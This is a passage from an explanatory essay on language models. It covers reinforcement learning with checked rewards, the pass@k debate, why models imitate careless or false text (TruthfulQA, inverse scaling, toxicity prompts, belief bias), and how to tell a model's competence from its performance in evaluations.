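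Rewriting would remove the insult from the forum reply about the skipping loop and keep the correct fix. It would also make the polite health page even neater, but the bad advice about antibiotics would remain. A rewriting model could correct that advice from its own knowledge, but allowing it to make corrections also lets it introduce errors. *RePro* (2025) describes one way to limit this risk by training the rewriting model to stay faithful to the source and then filtering its output for quality. Greater faithfulness should reduce the number of new errors, but it also preserves errors already in the source.

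It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the pages themselves. In both projects the rewriting model was larger than the models that learned from its text, so it may have passed on some of its own knowledge and habits. If later models train on too much text that earlier models wrote freely, they can lose rare material, an effect known as model collapse.

### Learning from checked answers

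In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns by attempting problems, no longer by imitating text. A program checks each final answer, comparing it with a known solution if the problem is mathematical, or running the code on a set of tests if it is a programming problem. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training adjusts the model to raise its expected reward.

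When continuing the pupil's badly answered quiz, a model trained on next-token prediction may favour "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. A checker scores "Sydney" 0 and "Canberra" 1, however rare the correct answer is in that context. The same difference applies in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on human games and then on puzzles, where only a sequence of moves that fully matched the solution earned a reward, so a blunder earned nothing even if most players would have made it.

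A common version of the method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, two correct attempts out of eight give an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely, since they scored 0.75 above average, and makes the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets no signal from the problems that most need a new approach.

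Consistent mistakes can prevent this kind of learning, just as they can make a majority vote wrong. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model to diagnose simulated failures in the training of other models. After fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples, the model scored 0.785 on the harder problems, compared with 0.311 for the base model in a pilot. Reinforcement learning after that gave no detectable improvement on familiar kinds of problem and only 0.33 points on a 100-point scale on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every attempt, so the model had few successes to learn from. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 60 steps, and a longer run might have improved the model more.

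Reinforcement learning can produce large gains on competition mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

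### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether a model gains new ability from such training or only uses what it learned in pretraining more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

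1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92.

Training that raises the 1 per cent to 50 would make the model far more useful, but it would barely change pass@256.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a larger test of the same two models, with these results:

| Attempts per problem | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
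| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The base model needed many more attempts, but it eventually solved as many problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had found the same pattern in several families of models, with the base models overtaking the ones trained with reinforcement learning when given enough attempts. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model find correct solutions more efficiently but don't give it new ways of reasoning. They found that training on a stronger model's answers could.

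Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right one in 256 tries. The base model also gave more varied answers than the trained model (9.4 different ones in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0), which would give it more chances to be lucky. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. So guessing isn't the whole explanation, but we can't tell from this check how often it helps on AIME.

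Further evidence suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of the ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which even incorrect rewards reproduced much of the gain, and in which training on a single problem gave most of the benefit of a full set. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from training.

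The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. The researchers let the base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Favouring the base model's more probable answers, which is close to the voting effect in chess, did not consistently improve results on AIME. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model often writes before checking its work, didn't help either, and forcing it in at fixed places cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The trained model seems to have learned when to check its work, which a fixed rule can't imitate.

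On some tasks, the starting model doesn't catch up with the version trained by reinforcement learning, even when both get hundreds of attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3 per cent of 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 per cent for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might shrink further, but the starting model still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did in eight. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of unseen software issues that a model fixed from 35.2 to 43.0 per cent on one attempt, and from 51.1 to 60.7 per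 cent within eight. Eight attempts are too few to show how many issues the starting model could eventually have fixed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model could gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do some of the time. Suppose that a problem has ten steps and that a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. It will almost never solve the whole problem, succeeding about six times in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the long problem about 35 per cent of the time. Longer training may matter for the same reason. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study called ProRL, which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite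 extensive sampling.

Part of the dispute is about what "ability" means. If a model has an ability whenever it succeeds once in 256 attempts, the AIME results suggest that practice added little. But if ability means what a model can do reliably, raising accuracy from 10 to 19 per cent is a gain, even if every correct solution was already possible. The second meaning is more useful for a user who asks once and can't check the answer. The first still matters to a developer, because the results on that measure suggest that poor pretraining could limit what later practice can achieve.

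Checked practice is also limited by what can be checked. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Many qualities of a good answer also have no automatic test. For example, a program can confirm that the beginner's loop now visits every item, but it can't as easily determine whether the reply should have included the word "genius".

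## Why does a capable model repeat false beliefs and poor writing?

A base model that continues the pupil's quiz with "Sydney" may still have learned that Australia's capital is Canberra. A simple calculation shows how clues about the writer can make a model less likely to give an answer it has learned.

### A mixture of authors

Suppose that every text comes from some kind of author, z. For a context x and a possible continuation y, the rules of probability give

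P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z), summed over all z.

P(z | x) is the chance that this kind of author is writing, given the text so far. P(y | x, z) is the chance that such an author would continue with y. The proof in the previous section gave every author the same weight, but here the weights depend on the text so far.

Imagine that 70 per cent of authors are careful and answer a certain kind of question correctly 95 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent are careless and are right 40 per cent of the time. With no clue about the author, a perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of

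0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785.

Now suppose the question is sloppily typed, and that a careless author is five times as likely to type it that way. The odds of a careless author rise from 30:70 to 150:70, which is a probability of about 68 per cent. The chance of a right answer falls to

0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.4 ≈ 0.575.

Other clues work in the same way. In the last two rows of the table, the page already contains wrong answers. Careless authors give wrong answers 12 times as often as careful ones (60 per cent of the time against 5 per cent).

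| Clue in the context | Chance that the author is careless | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 78.5% |
| Careful typing, five times as likely from a careful author | 8% | 90.7% |
| Sloppy typing, five times as likely from a careless author | 68% | 57.5% |
| One earlier wrong answer | 84% | 49% |
| Two earlier wrong answers | 98% | 41% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. It can predict the writing of both careful and careless authors, and only its estimate of who is writing changes. By the same reasoning, a model should tend to continue buggy code with more bugs.

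Training penalizes the model for ignoring these clues, for the same reason as in the earlier example of Paris and Copenhagen. If there are only two answers, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.99 even after sloppy typing has an average loss of 1.96, compared with 0.68 for a model that gives it 0.575.

This example is simplified. The formula holds for any text that can be sorted into kinds. The example assumes that a trained model comes close to the formula, but an actual model may give a clue too much or too little weight. The model has no list of authors, and people don't divide neatly into two groups. A lawyer who is careful about contracts may be careless about colds, or may be joking. The result also depends on the sampling method. A program that always picks the most likely answer would still be right when the correct answer has a probability of 57.5 per cent, and after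 one earlier error it would go wrong only if the careless authors shared the same mistake. The example also assumes that the model has learned the right answer.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often models repeat common misconceptions. It uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. Some false answers are not imitative, such as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few people would write that answer, so a model that predicts text better should make fewer such errors, but it should repeat popular falsehoods more often.

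The researchers wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 replied that it can help. They tested the first batch on GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

An answer counts as true if it contains no false claims, so "No comment" qualifies. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The human scores come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

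| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | 58% | 21% | 42% |

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

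The design of the test could explain some of this. Small models can score well by saying nothing useful, and Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid answering. GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers hadn't used to choose questions, showed the same trend. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. The researchers admit that a subtler weakness, related to the meaning of the questions, is harder to rule out.

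One result fits the mixture-of-authors explanation less well. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how many of GPT-3's answers were true, but not on how many were both true and informative. If a better prompt simply gave careful authors more weight, it should have produced more correct, useful answers. Instead, GPT-3 seems mainly to have become more evasive. Perhaps it had not learned many of the right answers well enough.

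### Where TruthfulQA stands now

Larger models no longer tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA team reported in a 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, that the most capable models now often get the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human level. Even base models seem to improve with size, although the team is unsure whether this also holds when models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for part of the improvement.

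It is less clear why larger base models stopped doing worse. They may be better at predicting that a serious answer follows a plainly worded question, which would lead them to imitate careful authors more. Their training data may also have included more pages that debunk popular myths, or it may have included the test itself. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of such contamination for TruthfulQA.

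Recent scores are also harder to interpret because the answer options can contain clues to the correct one. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong answers often paraphrased one another. If three answers to a question about breaking a mirror predict bad luck and the fourth says that the glass breaks, a test-taker can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about mirrors. The TruthfulQA team found little sign that models were exploiting this, but still replaced the format with a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer.

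A model can still often pick out the correct answers in the new version without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers alone, including their length and how many negations and hedging words they contain. It sorted answers into correct and incorrect ones with 68.9 per cent accuracy. Negation was the most useful clue, since the correct reply to a question about a myth is often "no". Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. They also cite an experiment in which a small language model that saw only the answer choices reached 83 per cent. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, because a model can know that "Coughing can stop a heart attack" is false without seeing the question.

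Namjoo and colleagues removed the 314 pairs of answers that contributed most to these patterns. Their classifier did barely better than chance on the remaining 476. The original findings about GPT-3 don't depend on these clues, because people judged answers that the model had written itself. But a high multiple-choice score today is weak evidence that a model has stopped imitating popular falsehoods.

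### Other tasks where larger models did worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) ran a public contest to find more tasks like TruthfulQA, on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They attribute the worse performance on one of the 11 winning tasks to "unwanted imitation", meaning that the model copies undesirable patterns from its training text. A model has to predict bad arguments as well as good ones to predict web text well, and a larger model should be better at both.

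The task tests a rule of logic called modus tollens. For example, a model is told that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must then say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does follow, but people often get this kind of inference wrong. On 1,236 such questions, the smaller models in most families scored close to 100 per cent and the larger ones close to zero.

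These scores don't mean that the small models could reason. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always said "Yes" would have scored 100 per cent, and one with a slight general leaning towards "No" would have scored zero. Imitation can explain the error only if people often make it in writing. When people checked a sample of the questions, 98.8 per cent of their answers were correct. They were working carefully and could look things up, so web text may well contain more errors, but nobody measured how many.

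This trend later reversed too. Two versions of GPT-4 had near-perfect accuracy. Among Google's PaLM models, the two largest scored higher than the medium-sized ones, but the largest still scored below the smallest.

Most of the other prize-winning tasks show that larger models can do worse for reasons other than copying human mistakes. In one, the prompt asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", and GPT-4 still scored below chance on this task. In another, models have to copy a sentence exactly, including a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the error, and some models with instruction training did so even more often.

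The typing-error task shows that sloppy text doesn't always lead to sloppy output. The prompt contained the misspelling "prios" and an instruction to repeat it, but the larger models wrote "priors", which is far more common in almost anyone's writing. A model therefore follows either the surrounding text or the most familiar wording, depending on which is the stronger clue.

### Harmless openings, abusive continuations

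Imitation affects how politely a model writes as well as how accurately. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first half to five models. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each half-sentence, up to 20 tokens long. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, estimated the probability that a reader would find each text toxic, and texts scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

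| Model | At least one toxic continuation in 25, after a harmless opening | The same, after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web text | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 44% | 82% |

A figure of 50 per cent means that there was an even chance of at least one abusive continuation in 25, not that half of all continuations were abusive. If every opening carried the same risk, a 2.7 per cent chance per continuation would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5. Even 2.7 per cent is a high rate for a program that finishes people's sentences.

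Calling the openings "harmless" is also slightly misleading. Toxic sentences are rare, so the researchers deliberately picked many of them, and half of their sample had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Only about 22,000 of the openings were toxic by themselves, so more than a third of the harmless openings came from sentences that were toxic as a whole. For these, an abusive continuation is sometimes just an accurate prediction. Many of the harmless openings that led every model to write something abusive contained an opening quotation mark or stopped at words like "full of".

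The model CTRL takes a label for the kind of text it should write. With the Wikipedia label and no opening text, it was clearly less abusive than the other models, but it was almost as abusive as they were once it had a sentence to continue. The label shifts the mixture towards encyclopedia writers, but a few words from a heated post can outweigh it. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google model, similarly found that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

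"RealToxicityPrompts" provides direct evidence that abusive output comes from the training text. It estimated that 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training set were toxic. Further training on selected non-toxic web pages reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48 to 23 per cent, while further training on toxic pages raised it to 77 per cent.

The exact figures depend on a flawed classifier. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80 per cent of the time on text generated by GPT-2. Classifiers of this kind also overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups or is written in African American English. All five models date from 2020 or earlier and had no post-training as assistants, so the figures don't describe current chatbots.

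### Arguments with believable conclusions

People also make systematic errors of reasoning. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.

Many people accept this argument. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", although both versions have the same form and are invalid. The readers who write essays, or are professors, might not include any students. In an older study that the researchers cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

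Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and tested people and several language models. Both groups did better when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. The models also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to solve. Instruction training made no consistent difference.

The similarity has two possible explanations. Models may copy the faulty arguments in their training text, as the mixture of authors suggests. Or the bias may help them predict text even if the text contains no bad arguments. Most written conclusions are believable, so a model can often predict the next sentence from what is true without working out what follows logically. If so, a model trained only on flawless textbooks might show the bias too. The researchers suggest changing the training text to test these explanations, but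 they did not do this themselves.

A second test, the Wason task, gives some evidence against simple copying. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7. People often choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The models were generally more accurate than people and made this mistake less often, but they more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule.

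### Do newer models still do this?

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) repeated the experiment with ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,280 arguments that covered every combination of validity and believability. For example, "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two of the models when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step.

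| Argument | Qwen2.5 32B, direct | Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | Qwen3 14B, direct | Qwen3 14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When the models answered directly, an unhelpful conclusion lowered Qwen2.5's score by about 35 points on average and Qwen3's by about 21. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop was about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and less than 2 for Qwen3. The models could therefore judge most of these arguments correctly, and their direct answers understated this ability.

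The models' errors also differ from the usual human ones. People's main mistake is accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3 did fairly well on those arguments, and its most common mistake was rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured how a model's internal activity differed between statements it judged true and false, and between arguments it judged valid and invalid. The two differences were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they added the "true" direction to the model's activity, the model changed its verdicts on validity. The model represents truth and validity in similar ways, so the bias involves more than repeating particular bad arguments. Either explanation could account for this similarity.

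Other recent work disagrees about how much step-by-step reasoning helps. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often kept the bias while appearing to reason, for example by treating the fact that birds aren't cows as a reason to call an argument valid. Those models had at most 512 tokens for their reasoning, which may have been too few. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues also report that models still endorse plausible but invalid arguments. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a research competition on this problem, with 960 arguments and a scoring rule that lowers a system's score if believability affects its verdicts.

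Newer versions of the Wason task show why it is hard to tell a bias from good reasoning. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing the items a rule mentions can raise accuracy. For example, if the rule is that a card with a D does not have a 3, D and 3 are the right cards to turn over.

Larger commercial models can also show strong biases on some tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information weakens it. On rules that hold by default but allow exceptions, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" only 3.5 per cent of the time. Its bias score was 0.94 on these questions but 0.25 on questions about properties that members of a category inherit. For GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.67 and practically zero. One open model's extended-thinking mode suppressed the bias. Since the results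 vary so much with the type of question, they don't look like a general habit of confirmation bias learned from people.

Models also fail to reproduce many human biases, even when they stand in for human survey respondents. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models for 16 effects found in a human sample. The models reproduced between five (Gemma-4-31B) and 11 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) of them. Five models reversed the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it. All six models used the best strategy in a guessing task, which was always to choose the likelier outcome, compared with 30 per cent of people.

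## Does a poor answer show that the model cannot give a better one?

Someone who sees a base model finish the pupil's badly answered quiz with "Sydney" can't tell whether it has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra. Defenders of language models have built a general argument on cases like this:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict how text written by people continues.
2. Much of that text is wrong, careless or joking.
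3. In some contexts, a poor continuation is therefore more likely than a good one.
4. In those contexts, a model that predicts well will write something poor, even if it would write something good elsewhere.
5. A poor continuation therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the model is unable to give a better one.

The first premise describes only pretraining. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a check, so when a chatbot gets a plainly worded question wrong, imitation explains the error less well than it would for a base model.

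The second premise is easy to confirm. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of Codex, its model for writing programs, to describe existing code. Its descriptions included "I just found this function online" and a disclaimer about a badly written test and someone else's solution, both similar to notes that programmers leave in their files. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft on the forum LessWrong, nost (2021) argues that much of predicting text is working out what mistakes the current writer would make and "making them right on cue".

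The third premise doesn't hold for every error. In another test, Codex had to write programs that carried out a chain of simple steps, such as removing every third character of a text. Each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. A programmer who can write two such steps can usually write ten, so imitation is a poor explanation for this failure.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is modest. It leaves open whether the model could have done better, and a failure can still count as evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has learned a certain fact. If it hasn't, it will answer wrongly 95 per cent of the time. If it has, it will still answer wrongly 60 per cent of the time after a sloppy prompt, but only 5 per cent of the time after a careful one. After one wrong answer to the sloppy prompt, the chance that the model has learned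 the fact is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

One wrong answer to the careful prompt lowers the evaluator's probability that the model can answer correctly to 0.05, whereas a wrong answer to the sloppy prompt barely changes it.

### The dispute over GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, had argued that GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote, and gave examples of its absurd replies. In 2020, a LessWrong user tried the same examples on GPT-3 and reported that it handled them well. The user reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, and set up a scene in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers questions clearly and correctly. When the user asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, GPT-3 wrote that Hawking answered eight. It then also wrote the user's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the right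 number. The user concluded that GPT-3 could often give better answers than it did.

Someone else in the thread asked GPT-3 about four plates with two cookies each. Over 20 attempts, it mostly answered four or listed several possible answers, until it wrote "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." Another participant rewrote the question as a numbered textbook exercise, and GPT-3 answered eight.

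The writer Gwern Branwen concluded from experiences like these that, as a general rule, sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is missing. A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so Gwern held that what matters is whether any prompt works.

This rule makes it easy to fool yourself. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, another LessWrong discussion, describes how casual users retry until they get a good reply, trim the text where it goes wrong, and share only the interesting transcripts. A reply argued that bad prompts and settings distort judgments of the model far more. For example, a program that always picks the most likely token can give the same wrong answer every time, even though sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always produce the right one. Both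 problems can occur, and the remedy for both is to fix the prompt and settings in advance and report every answer.

A LessWrong user called rictic reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense when prompted to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also thought the prompt was flawed, because people may say "yo be real" to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. To test the claim, he therefore added "I don't know" as a third option, along with three worked examples, and published every question he tried with this prompt.

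GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there were as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting was within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but meaningful. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave an actual answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that GPT-3 probably sorted the questions better than chance, but that the sample was very small and the sorting was certainly not reliable.

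The new prompt may have encouraged GPT-3 to imitate a cautious quiz contestant, since only one of its three worked examples contained a real answer. But when Davis tried some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had declined before. So caution doesn't explain why it didn't answer those questions correctly.

### Competence and performance

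Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence from performance, following Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the two terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A competent student may perform badly in an exam because of panic, while cheating can let a student perform well without competence.

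Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily accept that a model may pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, for instance by memorising the answers, but they rarely consider that a model may fail despite having that competence. Millière and Rathkopf see the assumption that a failed test always reveals a missing ability as one form of anthropocentric bias, their term for the habit of judging models by human standards without a good reason. They describe three other reasons a model can fail.

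Sometimes the test demands an extra skill. In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had only seen the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. A similar dispute concerns puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Some took this as a sign that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions, which the models were bad at.

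A model may also answer poorly because it has too little computation for the question. One experimental model refines its internal state in steps before it answers. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars to fit glow sticks. With the same question and parameters, its top choice was "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

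Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers have trained small models on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The models formed a general method for adding, but the answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until further training removed them. The idea of ideal conditions is hard to apply here, because a user couldn't have got the better answers by changing the prompt, only by changing the model itself.

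On Harding and Sharadin's conditional account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They add that the success must not be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the chatbot hasn't added anything. Similarly, a man who has memorised which of the test vases are forgeries hasn't shown that he can detect a new one. The method must work generally, but it doesn't have to be the one a person would use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model can't really add if it adds numbers differently from people.

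### Could this excuse any failure?

If an evaluator can blame every failure on the prompt, no test result could count against a model. A defender could claim that GPT-3 was able to answer whether Charlemagne smoked, but that nobody had found the right way to ask. By the same argument, any program could be credited with any ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. UNIFORM would therefore answer correctly in some possible run, but it would be absurd to say that it can answer the question.

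The linguist Roni Katzir objects to the distinction itself. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but he argues that a language model always computes its next-token probabilities in the same way from the same context, so its behaviour, including its failures, directly reflects its competence. The glow-stick model and the models that judge arguments far better when they reason step by step are counterexamples to his point about time. But Katzir is right that a language model doesn't get distracted or tired, so anyone who blames a failure on the conditions has to point to something in the prompt, the sampling or the amount of computation.

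To answer the objection, the defender therefore has to name the condition that caused the failure and predict that changing it will bring success, while other changes won't help much. The change must not supply the answer, and the success has to extend to questions that nobody used in finding the right conditions. For example, if GPT-3 miscounted cookies because it was writing dialogue for a story, the textbook format should also have worked for six plates with seven cookies each, while new names for the characters should have made little difference. The LessWrong thread contains one success in the textbook format, which suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it.

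A claim that a model has a hidden ability loses support each time a prediction based on it fails. The claim can't be refuted, because someone could always propose another prompt, but after many reasonable attempts have failed, the simplest explanation is that the model can't do the task.

### Changing the prompt and sampling many answers

An evaluator could replace the pupil's nine wrong answers in the quiz with correct ones and change nothing else. If the model now writes "Canberra", it must have already learned the name, because the nine correct answers are about other subjects and don't contain it. If it still writes "Sydney", the wrong answers were probably not the cause, although something else in the prompt might be.

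A success can mislead if the evaluator tried a hundred prompts and reported only the best. On a yes-or-no question, half of the prompts would succeed by chance. The evaluator should therefore use one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure success. According to nost, people who refine a prompt also put their own knowledge of language into it, so the result partly measures the person and the model working together.

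Prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Larger models tend to be better both at a task and at inferring the intended task from the prompt. In nost's view, testing with a single prompt therefore understates what each model can do and exaggerates how much better the larger one is at the task.

Sampling many answers helps show whether a model gives a good one rarely or never. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats a problem as practically impossible for a model if it fails all 128 attempts. Even then, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent (3/128), at the 95 per cent confidence level. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time would fail all 128 attempts in about one test out of 13.

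With many samples, a model can also succeed by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about addition and answers "What is six plus eight?" with a random whole number from 1 to 20. Its chance of writing 14 at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

An evaluator can check whether a correct answer was a guess by comparing how often it and each wrong answer appear, and by seeing whether the most common answer changes with the question. If the correct answer is 14, and the model writes it 30 per cent of the time and no other number more than 5 per cent of the time, it is probably not guessing. The evidence is stronger if the most common answer becomes 15 when the question is "seven plus eight". This would show that the model has learned something about addition, but not that it can add reliably, because it is right only 30 per cent of the time.

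### Comparing probabilities with prompted answers

A model may have learned a regularity of language but be unable to answer questions about it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned such regularities. In the direct method, they computed the probabilities that a model gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the prompted method, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was better English.

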